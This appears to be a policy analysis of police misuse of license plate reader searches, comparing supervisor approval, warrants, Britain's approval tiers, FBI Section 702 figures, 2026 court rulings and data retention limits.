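Suppose Officer 417 requests a search for the garage break-in by entering the plate, the offense type, the reason and case number 26-01873. A supervisor opens the case, finds the plate recorded by the neighbor's doorbell camera and approves the search. In an emergency such as a kidnapping, the search runs at once and the supervisor checks it before the end of the shift.

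Approval before the search involves the same comparison as a good hand audit, but it happens before the officer has learned anything. It should stop most officers who want to follow a former partner, because they would have to tell a colleague why they need to search her plate. It should also stop many searches run as favors, which are hard to find in a log afterward. It would do little against a chief who approves his own requests or a sergeant who approves everything.

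The main drawback of requiring approval before each search is the time it takes. Norfolk's officers ran about 115,000 searches a year. If a supervisor needed three minutes to check each one, that would take 5,750 hours a year, or nearly three full-time jobs. Officers would also have to wait for approval. In a small town at 3 a.m., there may be nobody to ask, so the emergency exception could become the normal way to search.

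A department could reduce the work of approving searches by requiring approval for only some of them. The best trigger for catching stalkers is probably repeated searches for the same plate. If an officer could search for a plate twice but needed approval for the third search, the officer in Shively, Kentucky, who allegedly averaged 16 searches a day, would have had to explain himself on the first day. A detective looking for a fugitive could get one approval for the whole case.

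### Britain's approval tiers

In Britain, the approval needed for a search depends on the age of the data and the seriousness of the case. Police forces send plate sightings to a national system, which keeps them for 12 months. The UK government's *NASPLE v3.5*, the current national standards for plate readers, sets out who may search how far back.

| Type of investigation | Examples | Past 90 days | 90 days to a year |
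|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and volume | Burglary, vehicle crime, traffic offenses | Any authorized user | An inspector's written authority |
| Serious | Rape, drug trafficking, a vulnerable missing person | Any authorized user | Any authorized user |
| Major | Murder, kidnapping, terrorism | Any authorized user | Any authorized user |
| Alleged police misconduct | Breaches of the police code of ethics | A superintendent's written authority | A superintendent's written authority |

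An inspector can approve a search of older records only if the victim reported the offense late, new evidence has appeared, or officers have worked diligently and haven't finished. An inspector can also move a lesser case into the serious category, for example because it involves a hate crime or a prolific offender, but must record why. The system logs each user's identity, justification and any authorization.

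The categories already allow for emergencies. A kidnapping counts as a major investigation, so nobody has to wait for a signature. The rules also do little to hinder most other work, since detectives usually want recent sightings.

For the same reason, the tiers offer little protection against stalking. A jealous officer usually wants to know where someone was last night, and any authorized user can look that up. An officer willing to lie could also claim to be working on a serious case and get a whole year of records. The tiers work better against honest overreach, such as a detective pulling a year of someone's movements over a minor theft.

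Some of the standards' less prominent rules might do more to prevent misuse. A force must close a user's account within 48 hours of their departure and suspend any account that goes unused for 90 days. The rules also ban screenshots, which the Pennsylvania officer sent his wife. Britain's approach still depends heavily on trust, and there don't seem to be public figures on how often inspectors refuse a request.

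### What changed when the FBI had to justify searches

The best numbers on prior justification come from FBI searches of data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The US government uses Section 702 to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, which also picks up many Americans' messages. FBI agents can search the data for an American's name or phone number. After a court criticized improper searches, the bureau changed its systems in 2021 and 2022 to require agents to choose to include this data instead of getting it by default, write a specific justification before reading the contents, and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.

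In April 2024, Congress went further and required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, with an exception for threats to life or of serious injury. The annual transparency reports of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence give these approximate counts:

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 million | Changes began midyear |
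| 2022 | 119,000 | Opt-in, written justification, approval for batches |
| 2023 | 57,000 | The same, with further tightening |
| 2024 | 5,500 | Approval for every search, from April |

The 2021 figure includes about 1.9 million searches related to one set of cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Even excluding those searches, the total fell by nearly 90 percent the following year. It fell by about 90 percent again in the year that approval became mandatory.

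Fewer searches don't necessarily mean less misuse, because agents may have given up useful searches too. But FBI auditors found that the share of searches meeting the bureau's standard rose from 82 percent before the changes to 96 percent after them. If accurate, that is a large improvement, though the FBI was auditing itself.

Most of the FBI's errors seem to have come from agents who misunderstood the rules or searched too broadly. The most similar plate-reader searches are those about noise complaints and school residency, so requiring approval first would probably reduce them sharply. The FBI's figures are weaker evidence of how approval would affect an officer who knows his search is forbidden and is prepared to lie.

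### What a warrant would add

To get a warrant, an officer swears to a written statement explaining why the search will probably turn up evidence of a crime. A judge then signs the warrant or refuses. The judge's independence from the police department matters most when the chief is the one misusing the system.

The Institute for Justice and EFF argue that police should need a warrant to search plate data. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the institute, says that without one these systems put people's movements "in the hands of every officer", and that stalking is a predictable result. EFF blames the lack of a warrant rule for the searches about pupils' addresses, job applicants and loud music. That seems right for most of them, since few officers would write a sworn statement about loud music, and a routine job check involves no crime for a judge to consider.

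A warrant requirement would also have helped with the Texas abortion search, which case numbers and supervisors would not have stopped. Prosecutors told deputies that Texas law didn't allow them to charge the woman, so a judge should have refused a warrant. The sheriff might have claimed an emergency, but a judge could have asked why the emergency began about two weeks after the abortion.

Police commanders object that waiting for approval would defeat urgent searches. Courts already let police act without a warrant when someone is in imminent danger, a suspect is fleeing or evidence is about to disappear. Hot-list alerts could also continue without a warrant. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court noted that judges in one area had approved emailed warrant requests in under 15 minutes. That is near the fast end of the range, and it leaves out the time an officer spends writing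 the request. If the whole process took an officer an hour per search, Norfolk's 115,000 searches a year would need the equivalent of about 55 full-time officers.

Requiring a warrant for every search would therefore mean far fewer searches. Some useful searches would be lost, because detectives often use plate data early in a case, when they have a suspicion but not enough evidence for a warrant. Officer 417 could probably get one because a camera caught the car at the scene, but an officer with only a vague description and an approximate time probably couldn't. Requiring warrants only for long histories, or for searches of other agencies' cameras, would avoid much of this loss.

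Advocates of warrants tend to say less about how a warrant rule would be enforced. Courts mainly enforce such a rule by excluding evidence from trial, which doesn't deter an officer who is tracking his ex-wife and never plans to go to court. He already breaks his department's rule against personal searches, and he could break a warrant rule too. To stop him, the software would have to refuse the search until someone else confirmed the warrant.

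Flock can't create a legal duty to get a warrant, and a company probably shouldn't decide when the police need one. But its software already blocks searches without an offense type, so it could easily offer a setting that holds a search until a supervisor or court clerk has entered the warrant.

### Norfolk, San Jose and the divided courts

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and courts have long held that drivers can expect little privacy on public roads. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for records of a phone's location over a long period. The main legal question now is whether plate sightings are more like those phone location records or like an officer watching a street.

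Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued the city over its network of more than 170 cameras, which had photographed one plaintiff's car 475 times in four and a half months and the other's 325 times (WHRO, 2026). On January 27, 2026, a federal judge ruled for the city. The judge concluded that Norfolk's network had not yet gone too far, but left open whether a larger one might someday.

The low number of sightings supports the city's case. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* points out that the phone records in *Carpenter* held about 101 locations a day. Of the two Norfolk cars, the one recorded more often averaged about 3.5 sightings a day. But a few sightings a day over several months can show where a driver works, worships and sleeps, and the number of sightings will rise as police add cameras.

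The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, as the Institute for Justice had announced in *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026). The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) urges the court to treat the program as a search under the Fourth Amendment. Such a ruling could lead to a warrant rule or to a less strict requirement, such as detailed limits set by legislators.

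In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, which extended constitutional limits to police searches of phone-location histories held by technology companies. On October 1, a federal judge in Oklahoma relied on it to throw out evidence in a drug case. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* that a deputy noticed a car with a California plate, searched Flock's national database, and found about 50 sightings of the car in several states over the previous month. He used them to question the driver, then searched the car and found methamphetamine. The judge ruled that the deputy had needed a warrant to search the car's history.

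In November a federal judge in Alabama reached the opposite conclusion, calling a sighting a "snapshot" of a car at one moment and declining to speculate about what Flock might be able to do later (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). That description is fair for one sighting, but it fits poorly when a search returns 50 of them.

Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argued before the Alabama decision that recent rulings point toward finding these searches unconstitutional. Smalley notes that most courts had previously allowed them. In a lecture included in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), the law professor Orin Kerr expects judges to split between requiring constitutional justification for every search of plate data and requiring it for none. Kerr thinks the middle positions most people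 would prefer make awkward rules, since a limit based on the number of cameras would encourage police to stay just below it.

Kerr's argument gives legislators a good reason to act. A judge would struggle to justify drawing the line at seven days instead of eight, but a legislature can simply choose a number.

The Institute for Justice is also suing San Jose in federal court. In November 2025, EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued the city in state court over warrantless searches. At the time, San Jose kept sightings for a year. Kerr described the Oklahoma decision as the first to hold that using Flock cameras is a Fourth Amendment search, so the San Jose federal suit hadn't produced such a ruling by early October. The state suit relies on California's constitution, so its plaintiffs could win even if federal courts side with the police.

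The Norfolk appeal was still undecided when Smalley wrote in October. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, heard arguments that month in another plate-reader case. If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court will have a strong reason to take up the question.

### The Senate inquiry and new legislation

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into plate readers and held a hearing on September 23, 2026. Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Flock's chief executive declined to testify.

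Hawley criticized plate-reader makers for relying on their customers to police themselves, according to *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators* (Robles, 2026). His complaint is reasonable, and a federal approval rule or storage limit would bind every department, whichever vendor it uses.

In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, Marlow (2026) told the senators on behalf of the ACLU that venture capital had pushed the industry toward more cameras, longer storage and wider sharing. Flock had decided a month earlier to shorten its default storage, which doesn't fully fit this account, although canceled contracts had by then given the company a commercial reason to do so.

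State laws and proposals address misuse at different stages. Idaho's attorney general wants legislators to make misuse a crime, so that officers could be punished after the search. The Institute for Justice campaigns for state laws against warrantless use. New Hampshire and Maine already limit how long police can keep the data.

### How long police keep sightings

Early deletion doesn't depend on judging an officer's motives, because nobody can search deleted records. New Hampshire gives police three minutes to delete a sighting unless it matches a wanted or missing vehicle. Maine allows 21 days. Flock's default storage period is falling from 30 days to seven, but agencies can change it.

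The table uses the Norfolk data to estimate roughly what an officer could learn. It assumes that cameras photograph a driver 3.5 times a day, the rate for the Norfolk plaintiff photographed more often, and that the officer wants every sighting of the driver for a year.

| Retention period | Sightings one search could return | Searches needed for a full year's record |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Britain's national system) | About 1,280 | 1 |
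| 30 days (Flock's old default) | About 105 | 13 |
| 21 days (Maine) | About 74 | 18 |
| 7 days (Flock's new default) | About 25 | 53 |
| 3 minutes (New Hampshire) | Nearly always none | About 175,000 |

Cutting storage from 30 days to seven removes about three-quarters of what one search can show. This helps most against an officer who looks once, out of curiosity or as a favor, and against outside agencies that search widely. It also makes rare events harder to find. If a woman visited a lawyer or a clinic one day in the past month, a single search would have about a 23 percent chance of covering that day.

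However, a week is enough to learn someone's routine. Most people go to work, the gym and a partner's home at least weekly, so 25 sightings can reveal much of what a stalker wants to know. Seven-day storage would also have hidden little from the Braselton chief, who searched for one plate about once a day on average. Shorter storage mainly forces a persistent stalker to search more often, which makes him easier to find in the log if someone sorts it.

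Under New Hampshire's three-minute storage limit, there would be less than a 1 percent chance at any random moment that the database held a sighting of a particular car. An officer would have to search every three minutes, or 480 times a day, to see every sighting.

But the officer could still add her plate to a hot list and wait for an alert, as the Florida deputy allegedly did with the actress. A state with very short storage therefore needs supervisors to approve hot-list entries. This adds little work, because officers add far fewer plates than they search for. Britain also makes its forces review each list every 28 days and deletes national lists that go 56 days without a review, which would remove a forgotten entry.

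### What early deletion costs

Shorter storage doesn't slow an officer's search, but it leaves some crimes unsolved. Victims of burglary or sexual assault may report the crime weeks later. A woman may realize only after a month that a man with no connection to the police has been following her, and old sightings of his car near hers could help prove it. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Security Management that departments should have to explain why they need 30 days when New Hampshire manages with minutes. Flock could help answer that question by publishing how many of the cases it advertises depended on sightings more than seven days old.

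Police can keep the sightings they need for investigations without keeping everyone's. An officer who learns of a crime within the retention period can save the relevant sightings to the case file. Britain's standards allow this, and after 12 months officers may use the saved data only for that investigation. Officers should need a case number to save anything, because otherwise one could quietly build a permanent record of a former partner's movements.

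A short storage period also protects drivers only if the agency enforces it and neighboring agencies adopt similar limits. The Institute for Justice reports that Leonardo cameras in Bangor, Maine, kept sightings beyond the state's 21-day limit, and that the company's technicians couldn't fix the problem when they learned of it. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) notes that retention periods vary across the connected databases. If one town deletes records after seven days and the next keeps them for 30, an officer searching both can still see three more weeks of a commuter's trips through the second town.
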